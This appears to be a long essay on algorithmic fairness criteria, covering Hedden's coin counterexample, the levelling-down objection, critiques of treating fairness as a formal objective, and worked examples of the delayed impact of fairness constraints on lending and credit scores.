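Each person receives a coin at random and then goes to one of two rooms, also at random. The coins are biased, and each carries a label with its true chance of landing heads. The algorithm has to predict whose coin will land heads. It reads the label, reports that number as the person's score, and predicts heads if the number is above one-half. No other method can be expected to do as well, and the algorithm takes no account of which room anyone is in. Suppose that the coins land exactly as often as their labels suggest:

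| | First room | Second room |
|---|---|---|
| Coins (chance of heads) | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Share of heads predictions that are right | 75% | 60% |

The algorithm violates demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity, although the base rates are equal. It makes more mistakes in the second room because the coins there are closer to even. Of the eleven criteria Hedden examines, his argument leaves only calibration as a possible requirement of fairness. He thinks calibration may well be necessary, because without it the same score would be different evidence about members of different groups. Violating any of the other ten may be a sign of unfairness but is not itself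 unfair. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, also argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness.

Hedden concedes that rooms differ from races and sexes, because people have not been oppressed for which room they are in, and the room does not affect how a coin lands. But one counterexample is enough to show that a condition is not necessary. He also limits his conclusion to predictions. Decisions based on a fair prediction can still be unjust, and he would usually correct the injustice elsewhere, as a city might cut low earners' income tax to offset a congestion charge. Where no such remedy is feasible, he accepts that designers may have good reason to alter a fair algorithm.

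Viganò and colleagues reply that the coins are a poor analogy for defendants. A coin's label describes that coin alone, and one could check it by tossing the coin many times. A court cannot release a defendant repeatedly to see how often he reoffends, so COMPAS has to rely on other people's behaviour. They regard judging a defendant this way as a wrong that needs justification. Part of the justification might be that the burden of mistakes falls proportionately on different groups, which a criterion such as equalized odds could express.

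This shows at most that some criterion could be necessary for predictions about people, not that any of them is, and the authors do not say otherwise. Hedden also has a variant that avoids the contrast between coins and people. In it, loan applicants are assigned to rooms at random, and any calibrated predictor is used to predict who will default. The error rates may differ between the rooms, but nobody is treated unfairly because of their room. The better reply is that social groups are not formed at random, and their history may give their members claims that people in the rooms lack.

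The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several other responses. Lily Hu doubts that even calibration does what Hedden wants, because everyone belongs to many groups at once and a score that is calibrated for men and women may not be calibrated for the old and the young. Only a perfectly accurate score would mean the same thing for every group. Benjamin Eva proposes that each group's average score should match its base rate. The coin algorithm meets this condition, since both averages are 50%. Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King look for equal care, and treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence of unequal care. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its designers could improve it without placing an unreasonable burden on others.

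Hedden's example refutes the claim that justice always requires equal rates. It does not rule out the more modest position of Weerts and colleagues that a particular criterion can become a fair demand under certain assumptions about how groups came to differ and how a decision affects people.

### Levelling down

Anyone who values equality for its own sake must also answer the levelling-down objection, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. A city could make access to public housing equal by abolishing public housing. If equality is good in itself, this would be an improvement in at least one respect, even though it helps nobody. Many people find that absurd because they think an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. Most egalitarians answer that they value welfare as well as equality, so they can call the change worse overall.

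Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that fairness software levels down by default. They ran tutorial examples from Fairlearn and a similar package, IBM's AI Fairness 360. With Fairlearn, they enforced three criteria in turn on census data, and each time the software closed the gap partly by raising the worse-off group's figure and partly by lowering the better-off group's. One of the IBM examples did the same on credit data. They also cite a study of image-recognition systems by Dominik Zietlow and others, in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap in true positive rates by lowering the average rate for every group. This evidence comes from tutorials and research code rather than a sample of systems in use, so it shows that the problem is easy to produce but not how common it is.

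To see why this happens, suppose a model screens 1,000 people in each of two groups for future lung cancer. In each group 100 people will develop it, and the model finds 60 of them in group A and 80 in group B. Lowering the threshold for group A finds 10 more cancers but adds 12 false alarms, and finding another 10 adds 40 more false alarms. Raising the threshold for group B misses 10 more cancers but avoids 8 false alarms, and missing another 10 avoids only 3 more.

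| Requirement | Cancers found in A | Cancers found in B | Cancers missed in total | Added false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 80 | 60 | 0 |
| Equal shares found, with the fewest mistakes | 70 | 70 | 60 | 4 |
| At least 70% found in each group | 70 | 80 | 50 | 12 |
| At least 80% found in each group | 80 | 80 | 40 | 52 |

An algorithm that must equalize the shares, and otherwise minimizes mistakes, sets both groups at 70. That adds 4 mistakes, compared with 32 for raising group A to 80 and 9 for lowering group B to 60. Ten people in group B lose an early diagnosis, which does not help group A, because its improvement came entirely from its own lower threshold. Judged only by the gap between the groups, the result is a complete success.

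Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with a minimum, requiring every group to have at least a certain selection rate, true positive rate or other level of performance. Making a group worse off then does nothing to help meet the requirement. On the census data, they raised women's selection rate to match men's without lowering men's. This reduced accuracy more than ordinary demographic parity did, and someone still has to decide how high to set the minimum.

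It is difficult to check whether a model meets a minimum for every group when some groups are small. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) offers a lenient test, under which a model counts as fair until the data show otherwise, and a strict one, under which it counts as unfair until the data show otherwise. Suppose the minimum is 70% accuracy and a group has 50 members in the data. By the paper's formulas, the model fails the lenient test if it gets 29 or fewer of them right, and passes the strict test only if it gets 40 or more right. If it gets 30 to 39 right, the verdict depends on who bears the burden of proof.

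A minimum entitles a patient in group A to a certain standard of care however well group B does, so her complaint no longer depends on comparing the groups. Someone who thinks equality matters in itself would still object if screening found 70% of cancers in one group and 80% in the other, even if both rates met the minimum. But levelling down need not trouble someone who thinks in terms of individual claims, because no patient in group A has reason to want worse screening for group B.

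However, minimum levels do not remove the danger in lending. In the worked example, the bank reached demographic parity without refusing any more applicants in group B. With a minimum selection rate of 45%, it would have made the same 50 loans in group A, and 25 of those borrowers would still have defaulted.

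## The case against stating justice as an objective

A minimum standard, like demographic parity, is a formula that someone writes down before the algorithm makes any decisions. If the formula harms people, the remedy on the proxy view is to find one closer to the designer's intent. Narayanan thinks it is a mistake to look for such a formula at all. An algorithm is one part of a court, a bank or a welfare office, and what happens to people depends on the whole institution. Asking whether the algorithm alone is fair is therefore a category error, like asking whether a single musician is playing in harmony. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) had already made this charge in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. They blamed abstraction, the programmer's habit of describing a component by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything around it.

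### What the criteria leave out

Narayanan calls fairness a proxy for justice, and his first complaint is that it narrows the questions people ask. Suppose ProPublica had found that COMPAS had equal error rates for black and white defendants. Courts that used such scores to decide detention would still be locking people up for crimes they had not yet committed, and legal scholars have long disputed whether a state may do that. Defendants might still have no way to challenge their scores. Green and Hu (2018), in *The Myth in the Methodology*, add that COMPAS misclassified many defendants of both races, which is a problem even if the rates match. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, imagine a judge who satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds by denying parole to everyone, whatever the facts.

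Hiring software shows the same gap in practice. Some products score applicants on recorded video interviews, and their vendors advertise that they have passed audits for bias. A lottery would also pass an audit for demographic parity, and as far as Narayanan knows, no vendor has let outsiders check whether its scores predict job performance. When journalists tested one such product, Retorio, the same video scored much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. Employers mostly use these tools to fill low-paid jobs in shops and call centres, so the indignity of performing for a machine falls mainly on poorer people. A criterion that compares groups within one employer's decisions cannot detect this.

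In other cases, the main problem was that people had no way to appeal. In the 2010s, the Dutch authorities used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud, and the resulting scandal brought down the government in 2021. Equalizing the rate of false accusations across groups would not have let anyone contest an accusation. Selbst and colleagues point out that the law often treats fairness as a matter of procedure. If an American employer interviews 30% of the women who apply and 50% of the men, the women's rate is 60% of the men's, below the 80% that regulators use as a guideline. That only opens the inquiry. The employer can answer that its test is related to the job, and the applicants can then try to show that it refused an equally effective and less discriminatory alternative. Software that enforces the 80% figure leaves out these later steps.

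Narayanan picked these cases to make a point, and he also mentions some that went better. Amazon scrapped a gender-biased résumé screener, and British police changed a tool that flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods. He thinks these better outcomes are rare. He also admits that it is hard to tell whether the push for fairness has held back deeper reforms or merely failed to bring them about.

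### Political choices

Narayanan's second complaint is that fairness criteria make political choices look technical. In 2016, reporters found that white residents were more than twice as likely as black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the neighbourhoods for cost and efficiency. Narayanan considers the result unjust because it perpetuates old inequalities, but he asks how small the gap would have to be to count as just, and how much of the country's past injustice a retailer has to repair. Scholars can devise a fairness definition to support almost any answer. He thinks the public has to settle the matter, and that a criterion most people reject will meet fierce resistance however good the philosophy behind it.

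The data can also shift policy without anyone deciding to change it. Green and Hu list four aims of a criminal sentence: to prevent the offender from committing more crimes, to deter others, to rehabilitate, and to punish justly. Only the first has rigorous measurements that suit machine learning, namely records of reoffending. A judge who sees a risk score before sentencing may therefore give more weight to locking people up. Green and Hu present this as a danger and do not measure how much sentences change. But the mechanism is plausible, and it would operate even if the score satisfied every fairness criterion.

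Fazelpour and Lipton also object to the phrase "the impossibility of fairness", which some researchers use for the results of Chouldechova and of Kleinberg and others. People who take these statistical results to be about fairness itself may conclude that every choice is equally defensible. Fazelpour and Lipton read the theorems as a limit on what one institution can do. A bank, for example, controls only its own decisions, and no choice of loans can undo the history that gave its applicants different base rates.

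Narayanan's most far-reaching argument comes from a 1959 essay by the political scientist Charles Lindblom, *The Science of "Muddling Through"*. Lindblom observed that officials compare a few specific policies and discover how much they value freedom against security by choosing one. They rarely agree on their values before looking for a policy. For example, an official might accept ten more missed court dates in return for releasing 100 more defendants, but refuse 100 more missed dates in return for releasing 1,000. A formula can include a rate that changes, but the official does not know what rates to put in it until she sees the options. This argument goes further than the one from incomplete contracts because it applies even to situations that everyone foresaw.

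Leaving the answer to politics could harm the protected group, a danger Narayanan does not dwell on. The group is often a minority, and the majority may be content to leave it disadvantaged. Anti-discrimination law exists partly for this reason, and a fixed rule may protect the group better than a debate it is likely to lose.

### A pretrial risk tool

Suppose a county buys a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date. The developer has trained it to make as few mistakes as possible while keeping its false positive rates equal for black and white defendants. The table lists some of the decisions that this objective leaves out. Who makes each decision varies from place to place.

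| Decision | Who usually makes it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to predict risk at all | Legislators | They could instead release people accused of non-violent crimes by default |
| Which outcome to predict | Officials and the developer | A missed court date may mostly indicate poverty |
| Whom to arrest and charge | Police and prosecutors | Their biases enter the records that the tool learns from |
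| How much risk justifies detention | Officials, the developer or the judge | Someone has to weigh liberty against safety |
| Whether to follow the recommendation | The judge | The defendant's fate depends on the ruling, whatever the score |
| How a defendant can contest a score | Legislators and courts | The records may contain errors |
| Whether to keep the tool's original purpose | Local politicians | After an election, they could use a tool meant to empty jails to fill them |

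A developer might guarantee that the racial gap in detention will stay below some limit if the court uses the developer's thresholds. Selbst and colleagues note that the guarantee may fail if judges follow the tool only some of the time, or depart from it more often for one group. Something similar happened in Kentucky, where risk assessment helped white defendants more than black ones, according to a study by Megan Stevenson that Narayanan cites. The two groups gained about equally within any one county, but judges in mostly white rural counties had relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities.

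In a hypothetical example, 800 of 1,000 white defendants are in rural counties, compared with 200 of 1,000 black defendants. If the tool leads rural judges to release another 20% of their defendants and urban judges another 5%, then 170 more white defendants go free but only 80 more black ones, a gap that the tool's error rates would not have predicted.

Requiring judges to follow the tool would not necessarily be an improvement. They often overrule it for moral reasons its designers left out, such as the lower culpability of young defendants. In one study, a tenth of judges outperformed the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently because they had information that it lacked.

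The Kentucky case is strong evidence against judging a tool by its own statistics, but weaker evidence against formulas in general, because a model that included the counties and their judges could have predicted the gap. Selbst and colleagues themselves recommend modelling at least one social element, such as the judge, along with the software. They add that some institutions may be too complex to model, and that designers should then resist introducing the technology.

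### Getting there from an unjust start

Even if everyone agreed on what a just society looks like, they might not know how to get there. Fazelpour and Lipton compare fairness criteria to what philosophers call ideal theory, which describes a perfectly just world and measures how far the actual one falls short. Measuring the shortfall does not identify its cause. At American universities, admissions of both Asian and black students can violate demographic parity relative to white students. Asian students appear to be ahead despite a history of discrimination, while black students are behind because of one. A rule that closes every gap would treat the two cases the same way.

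Fazelpour, Lipton and Danks (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and the Situated Dynamics of Justice*, extend this into an argument about transitions. Specifying an end state does not specify how to reach it, and the possible routes can differ morally. One series of reforms might quickly produce a decent result, while another does more harm at first but eventually gets closer to the ideal. Someone must decide how much today's applicants should bear for the sake of later ones. A route can also depend on other people's cooperation. In a simulation in the paper, only some employers adopt a version of demographic parity, and the workforce becomes segregated because disadvantaged applicants go to those employers while advantaged applicants go elsewhere.

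In another of their examples, the better of two candidates for a job serving racist customers belongs to a minority. If a hiring algorithm predicts success on the job, it may rank her second, which gives in to the customers' racism. If it ignores the customers, she may get the job and then receive poor appraisals that damage her career. No metric for a single decision can settle which choice is right, because that depends partly on what the employer does afterwards.

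Fazelpour and colleagues therefore want people to judge whole trajectories, including how well a reform would survive if others failed to cooperate. They reject a simpler alternative from the political theorist Jon Elster, who would remove known biases from the decision procedure and then accept whatever results, because calling something a bias already assumes some idea of a good decision. But their own proposal gives little practical guidance. A bank would know which questions to ask about a lending policy but would have no general way to weigh the answers.

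### The reply: a rule is unavoidable

Defenders of formal criteria can answer that institutions have to decide by some rule anyway. A bank that declines to choose a fairness criterion still has a lending policy that produces certain approval rates. A judge who relies on instinct also detains people above some level of risk, but nobody can inspect or contest that threshold. Narayanan partly agrees. He notes that bias is easier to measure in centralized software than in thousands of scattered human decisions, and he wants goals explicit enough for the public to read. One of his complaints about algorithms for allocating donor organs is that they came to favour total benefit over other values with little public debate.

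Formal work has also exposed harms that well-meaning people had missed. Liu and colleagues' lending model is one example. Fazelpour and colleagues describe another, caused by seemingly harmless methods that hide applicants' gender from a model but still require it to admit men and women at equal rates. On data from a graduate programme in computer science, the model met this requirement by favouring subfields that attract more women, such as human-computer interaction. Women who applied to the most male-dominated subfields were worse off as a result.

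Calculation can even support radical criticism of detention. If detention harms a defendant by L, and the crime it prevents would harm a victim by H, then detention does more good than harm only when the probability of the crime exceeds L/H. If L is half of H, the defendant must be more likely than not to commit the crime. Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked survey respondents whether they would rather be the victim of various crimes or spend various periods in jail. The answers implied that even short stays are so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify them, and that no existing tool can identify people who are that dangerous. Narayanan cites this study with approval. This calculation leaves out any right not to be jailed for a crime one has not committed, but including that right would strengthen the conclusion.

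A further reply is that there is no category error. Lazar and Stone, in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, argue that a model's worse performance for a systematically disadvantaged group can be grounds for moral criticism whatever its downstream effects. If a risk score were little better than guesswork for black defendants, it would be open to criticism even if judges ignored it. This seems right, and it means that some moral claims do apply to the algorithm itself. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) contends that neither this theory nor the statistical and causal ones can fully explain why two crime-forecasting algorithms seem morally different. That gives Narayanan some support, but a new theory might still explain the difference.

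The critics' position is milder than the phrase "category error" suggests. Fazelpour and Lipton, like Narayanan, accept fairness metrics as diagnostics. Selbst and colleagues say designers do not have to give up mathematics, and Green and Hu praise research on how predictions feed back into society. But none of them accepts that satisfying a metric proves a system is fair, or that engineers have the authority to choose the metric for everyone else.

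These concessions allow for a procedure that Lindblom might have recognized. The bank's regulator could compare the four lending policies in the worked example by their approval rates, defaults and profits, choose one after public argument, and reconsider it a few years later. The formula would record a political decision without replacing it. But to choose well, the regulator would have to know how each policy affects borrowers' later prospects, which the table does not show.

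## When a fairness constraint harms the group it protects

Repaying a loan usually raises a borrower's credit score, and defaulting lowers it. Liu and colleagues added this effect to a model of a bank's lending decisions to predict how each policy affects borrowers' later prospects. They call a fairness criterion's effect on those prospects its delayed impact.

In their simulation, a repaid loan adds 75 points to the borrower's score and a default removes 150. With these figures, the unconstrained policy in the worked example raises the average score of group A's 200 applicants by 10.5 points. Equalized odds raises it by 7.5, equal opportunity by 3.75 and demographic parity by 1.1. All three criteria give the protected group more loans but a smaller gain than the unconstrained policy, which only maximizes profit. The extra loans go to middle scorers, half of whom default, so each extra loan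 lowers the borrower's score by 37.5 points on average.

Other numbers can give the opposite result, and the model is useful mainly because it shows what the result depends on.

### Two break-even points

The model has two functions of an applicant's score x. The first, u(x), is the bank's expected utility from a loan to someone with that score, and the second, Δ(x), is the expected change in that person's score. If ρ(x) is the chance that the person repays, then in the lending case

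u(x) = u₊ρ(x) + u₋(1 − ρ(x))

Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x))

Here u₊ is the bank's profit on a repaid loan and u₋ its loss on a default, while c₊ and c₋ are the borrower's gain and loss in points. Both losses are negative numbers. The chance of repayment depends only on the score, not on the borrower's group.

A policy sets the probability τ(x) that an applicant with score x gets a loan, separately for each group. If π(x) is the share of a group with score x, the group's average score changes by

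Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x)

People who do not get a loan keep the score they had. The bank's total utility is a similar sum, with u(x) in place of Δ(x), taken over both groups and weighted by each group's share of the population. Liu and colleagues say a policy causes active harm to a group if it lowers the group's average score, and relative harm if it leaves the average lower than the unconstrained policy would. In the example with 400 applicants, all three criteria caused relative harm and none caused active harm.

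An example with more score levels can produce every outcome. Suppose the bank now loses 4 units on each default and earns 1 unit on each repaid loan, and the score changes are still +75 and −150.

| Chance of repaying | Share of group A | Share of group B | Bank's expected profit per loan | Borrower's expected score change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10% | 60% | +0.75 | +63.75 |
| 0.85 | 20% | 30% | +0.25 | +41.25 |
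| 0.70 | 20% | 5% | −0.50 | +7.5 |
| 0.50 | 25% | 5% | −1.50 | −37.5 |
| 0.30 | 25% | 0% | −2.50 | −82.5 |

The bank breaks even on a borrower with an 80% chance of repaying, while the borrower breaks even at a two-thirds chance. On average, a loan to anyone in between, such as the people with a 70% chance, would benefit the borrower but lose the bank money.

### The outcome curve

Both functions rise with the score. So if the bank is going to lend to a given share of a group, it does best for itself and for the group's average score by starting with the highest scorers and working down. The selection rate then determines the whole policy, and one can draw the group's average score change as a function of that rate. This is the outcome curve. For group A it passes through these points:

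| Share of group A that gets a loan | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in A's average score | 0 | +6.4 | +14.6 | +16.1 | +6.75 | −5.6 | −13.9 |

The curve is concave, which means that its slope never increases as the bank lends more. If the bank raises its lending rate slightly, the new loans go to the highest-scoring applicants it had refused, and the slope of the curve is their expected score change, Δ(x). The next applicants score no higher, so their expected change is no larger. Once more lending begins to hurt the group, any further increase therefore cannot help it.

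Without a constraint, the bank lends to the top two levels, which make up 30% of group A. The curve peaks at 50%, when everyone with a 70% chance of repaying also has a loan. It falls back to its unconstrained value at 54% and reaches zero at about 83%. A constraint therefore helps group A if it raises the lending rate to between 30% and 54%. It causes relative harm above 54% and active harm above 83%. A rate below 30% would also cause relative harm, because the bank would refuse people who would probably have repaid.

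Group A can fall further behind group B even as its average score rises. The unconstrained bank lends to 90% of group B, whose average rises by 50.6 points, so the gap between the groups grows by 36 points. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that in their model the harm of wrongly refusing people appears as a growing disparity of this kind. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) describes a natural remedy, requiring the bank to equalize the two groups' welfare. If welfare meant the change in score, though, the bank could equalize it here only by levelling down. Group A can gain at most 16.1 points, so group B would have to give up more than two-thirds of its gain.

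### Why the unconstrained bank causes no active harm

Liu and colleagues assume that the bank is more cautious than the borrower's interest requires. Formally, Δ(x) is positive whenever u(x) is. In the lending case, this holds if the bank's ratio of loss to profit (here 4 to 1) is larger than the borrower's ratio of points lost to points gained (here 2 to 1). They justify the assumption on the grounds that a bank loses the money it lent when a borrower defaults but earns only the interest when a borrower repays.

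The unconstrained policy therefore never causes active harm. The bank lends only where it expects a profit, and every such loan has a positive expected effect on the borrower's score, so the total expected effect is positive. By the same reasoning, the unconstrained bank never lends past the peak of the curve. It usually stops short of the peak, so a fairness constraint can do good.

The result depends heavily on the assumption. If fees and collateral reduced the bank's loss on a default to 0.4 units, the bank would profit slightly even from borrowers with a 30% chance of repaying, so it would lend to everyone in group A. The group's average would then fall by 13.9 points even without a fairness constraint. Critics of predatory lending worry about roughly this kind of lender. The assumption may also fail in university admissions, another of the paper's examples. When a student drops out,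 the college loses some scholarship money and perhaps some standing, but the student may lose years and be left with debt.

### Demographic parity and the size of the group

Under demographic parity, the bank keeps raising the common lending rate as long as

g(A) × u(A's next borrower) + g(B) × u(B's next borrower) > 0

where g(A) and g(B) are the groups' shares of the population. At a rate of 80%, for example, the next borrower in group B earns the bank 0.25 units on average and the next one in group A costs it 2.5. If group A is 5% of the population, the bank still comes out ahead, because 0.95 × 0.25 is more than 0.05 × 2.5. It would rather make many bad loans to a small group than give up good loans to a large one. If group A is 10% of the population, the same step loses money, and the bank stops at 75%.

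| Group A's share of the population | Common lending rate | Change in A's average score | Effect on group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | −5.6 | Active harm |
| 10% | 75% | +6.75 | Relative harm |
| 20% | 60% | +12.4 | Relative harm |
| 40% | 50% | +16.1 | Improvement |
| 70% | 30% | +14.6 | None |

The people in group A and the criterion are the same in every row. In the last row, the bank reaches parity entirely by levelling down, cutting group B's rate from 90% to 30%.

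Liu and colleagues prove general versions of these results. Take any lending rate above the one that the unconstrained bank would choose for group A and below the one it would choose for group B. Demographic parity pushes lending past that rate if group A's share of the population is smaller than

1 / (1 − u(A's next borrower) / u(B's next borrower))

At 83%, where active harm begins, the two profits are −2.5 and 0.25, so the critical share is 1/11, or about 9%. Active harm is possible only if lending to group A at group B's unconstrained rate would lower group A's average score. They also prove that when the unconstrained bank lends to a smaller share of group A than of group B, and stops short of group A's peak, demographic parity helps over some range of population shares. In this example, the range runs from one-third to 60%, and many of the groups that fairness criteria are supposed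 to protect make up less than one-third of the population.

A fairness constraint can actively harm a group on average even when most of the extra borrowers benefit. When group A is 5% of the population, parity means 600 more loans for every 1,000 people in the group, of which 310 are repaid and 290 end in default. The average score falls because a default lowers a borrower's score by twice as many points as a repayment raises it. Someone who thinks informed applicants have a right to take the risk could accept these numbers and still object to refusing loans to the 310 who would repay.

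### Equal opportunity

Without a constraint, the bank approves 44% of the applicants in group A who would repay and 93% of those in group B. Equal opportunity requires these rates to be equal. When group A is 5% of the population, the cheapest way to equalize them is to lend to 75% of group A and reduce the share of group B that receives loans from 90% to 84%. Group A's average then rises by 6.75 points, which is relative harm because it would have risen more without the constraint. Demographic parity would have caused active harm by lowering the average.

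Equal opportunity does less harm here because loans to low scorers do little to satisfy it. Only three in ten borrowers at the lowest score level will repay, so at some point refusing a few good applicants in group B costs the bank less than lending to more low scorers in group A. This protection depends on the relative sizes of the groups. If group A were 4% of the population, the bank would leave its lending to group B unchanged and lend to 86% of group A, whose average score would fall by 2.6 points.

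Liu and colleagues identify conditions under which equal opportunity is the safer criterion. They assume that the two groups' score distributions have the same shape, with group A's shifted downwards, that the chance of repayment rises linearly with the score, and that lending to everyone in group A who scores above the group's average would raise that average. Under these conditions, equal opportunity leads to improvement wherever demographic parity does, and also in some cases where demographic parity causes active harm. The ranking can reverse under other conditions, so Liu and colleagues conclude that neither criterion is better in general.

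Equal opportunity can also lead the bank to lend to fewer people in the protected group than it would with no constraint. Demographic parity never does this as long as the unconstrained bank favours group B. Equal opportunity does it when the chance of repaying varies widely within group A. Suppose that 60% of group A has a 95% chance of repaying and the other 40% has a 30% chance. In group B, 70% has a 95% chance and the other 30% has a 70% chance. If each group is ranked by chance of repaying, group B's chance is at least as high as group A's at every rank, and the unconstrained bank lends to 70% of group B and only 60% of group A.

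But group A's low scorers hardly ever repay, so nearly all of its would-be repayers are high scorers who already get loans. The bank approves 83% of the would-be repayers in group A and 76% of those in group B, where many of them are among the 30% of applicants it refuses. By this measure, the bank treats group B worse. If group A is a minority, the cheapest correction is to reduce its lending rate from 60% to about 55% by refusing people with a 95% chance of repaying, which doesn't help anyone in group B.

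### A penalty in place of a constraint

Suppose that the designer replaces the parity constraint with a penalty of λ times the gap in lending rates. In the five-level example, with group A at 5% of the population and profit measured per applicant, the outcome depends on λ as follows:

| λ | Share of A that gets a loan | Gap in lending rates | Change in A's average score | Profit per 1,000 applicants, before the penalty |
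|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.025 | 30% | 60 points | +14.6 | 505 |
| 0.025 to 0.075 | 50% | 40 points | +16.1 | 500 |
| 0.075 to 0.125 | 75% | 15 points | +6.75 | 481 |
| Above 0.125 | 90% | None | −5.6 | 463 |

A small fairness penalty λ helps group A, but a larger one harms it. The gap keeps shrinking as λ grows, so someone who watched only the gap would think that every increase was an improvement. This is a Goodhart effect, and it fits the proxy view's prediction that harm should grow with optimization pressure. Liu and colleagues prove that a stronger penalty always moves the bank's policy away from the unconstrained one and towards the fully constrained one. Since the outcome curve is concave, group A's average either moves in one direction or rises and then falls as the penalty grows.

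The early benefit comes entirely from people with a 70% chance of repaying, which is between the two break-even points. If group A had nobody in that range, even the weakest effective penalty would lower its average. The first example, with 400 applicants, had nobody in that range because the bank and the borrowers both broke even at two-thirds.

Moving from full parity back to a λ of 0.05 would raise group A's average by 21.7 points and the bank's profit by 8%, and would leave lending to group B unchanged. *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (2019) concludes that always preferring the classifier that is fairer by a parity measure will sometimes violate the Pareto principle, which holds that a change is good if it makes some better off and nobody worse off. This example illustrates that conclusion for group averages, not for individuals, since some people in group A would lose a loan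 they would have repaid.

*Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (2020) helps explain the harm by showing that a bank that maximizes profit under a parity constraint behaves as if it also cared about welfare, with a positive weight on selecting people in the disadvantaged group and a negative weight on selecting people in the advantaged one. In the example, a λ of 0.1 is equivalent to paying the bank a bonus of 2 units for every loan to group A. The bonus is the same whether the borrower will almost certainly repay or probably default.

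The bonus also depends on group A's size, because it equals λ divided by the group's share of the population. If group A is 10% of applicants, a λ of 0.1 brings the group to the peak of its outcome curve. At 5% the same λ causes relative harm, and at 3% it causes active harm. A bank that found a good penalty in one city and applied it in another could therefore harm group A even if borrowers with the same score were equally reliable in both.

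### The credit-score simulation

To see whether these effects could arise with realistic data, Liu and colleagues used a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. The scores came from the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), for which its staff linked credit records to demographic information from the Social Security Administration. The scores ranged from 300 to 850, and a person counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months. The simulation compared black and non-Hispanic white people, whom it treated as 18% and 82% of the population.

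When the bank's loss on a default was 4 times its profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity caused active harm to the black group. Equal opportunity did not, and it had nearly the same effect on the group's average score as the unconstrained policy. When the loss was 10 times the profit, no criterion caused active harm.

A constraint does less damage when defaults cost the bank more. A more cautious bank lends to fewer people in group B, so parity requires fewer loans to group A. The point at which lending begins to lower group A's average does not change, because it depends only on how loans affect borrowers. In the five-level example with group A at 5%, an unconstrained bank with a ratio of 10 to 1 would lend to only 10% of group A and 60% of group B. Demographic parity would raise group A's lending rate to 60% and its average gain from 6.4 points to 12.4. With the ratio at 4 to 1, parity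 lowered the group's average by 5.6 points.

The simulation shows that demographic parity could cause active harm given real score distributions and default rates, but it is not evidence that any bank has caused such harm. No lender followed these policies, and the researchers assumed the score changes of +75 and −150 points rather than estimating them from the data. The default records also describe how people managed existing accounts, and someone who got a loan only because of a fairness constraint might behave differently.

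Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) reused the same data in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*. They gave the bank an objective that combined its own losses with a measure of unfairness, and varied the weight on fairness from 0 to 1. After one round of loans had changed people's scores, they applied each policy again to the same population with its new scores. They also lowered the score of everyone the bank refused by 50 points.

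Their first measure of unfairness was the refusal rate of the worse-off group, which a bank cannot improve by refusing more white applicants. With the usual score changes of +75 and −150, for every weight below about 0.19 there was a larger weight that would have left the bank and the worse-off group at least as well off on these measures, and at least one of them better off. At a weight of 0.19, the minimum score for black applicants was about 580, compared with 655 for a bank that ignored fairness. The bank benefits because some of the people just below its break-even point repay and come back as better customers. This effect is stronger when repayment raises scores more. The critical weight was about 0.09 if repaying added 37.5 points, and about 0.27 if it added 150.

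When Valdrighi and colleagues instead measured unfairness by the gap in refusal rates, the advantage to the bank disappeared, and its later losses were lowest when it gave fairness no weight. The bank narrowed the gap partly by refusing more white applicants, who are the majority. In their simulation too, a little pressure towards fairness can be useful, but this depends on whether the criterion rewards levelling down.

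They also found that a fairness constraint can harm applicants while appearing to help them. In an extreme version of the simulation, defaulting lowered a person's score and nothing could raise it. They judged the bank by the accuracy of its decisions, so refusing someone who would have repaid counted as an error. As the weight on fairness rose from zero, black applicants became less likely to repay, yet the bank's accuracy improved and the refusal rate of the worse-off group fell. Loans had pushed some borrowers into default, and when they applied again, the bank was right to refuse them. An auditor who checked only accuracy and refusals would have missed the harm and approved the policy.

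### When the bank underestimates the protected group

So far the bank has known each applicant's true chance of repaying. Suppose instead that it underestimates this chance for people in group A, perhaps because its records leave out rent they paid on time. Liu and colleagues prove that the bank then lends to fewer people in group A than it would with accurate scores, both without a fairness constraint and under demographic parity. The same is true under equal opportunity if the error also makes the bank underestimate the share of group A's repayers it approves.

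This widens the range in which constraints help. In the five-level example, suppose the bank believes that the people in group A with an 85% chance of repaying have only a 70% chance. Without a constraint, it lends to only 10% of the group, and the group's average rises by 6.4 points instead of 14.6. Any rate between 10% and 75% would be better than that, whereas with accurate scores the range was 30% to 54%. If group A is 10% of the population, demographic parity still leads to a rate of 75% and a gain of 6.75 points. This was relative harm when the gain without a constraint was 14.6 points, but it is a slight improvement over 6.4.

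Active harm is harder to avoid this way. If group A is 5% of the population, parity still leads to a rate of 90%, and the group's average still falls by 5.6 points. A larger error could make the bank stop earlier, because it would expect to lose more on each extra loan.

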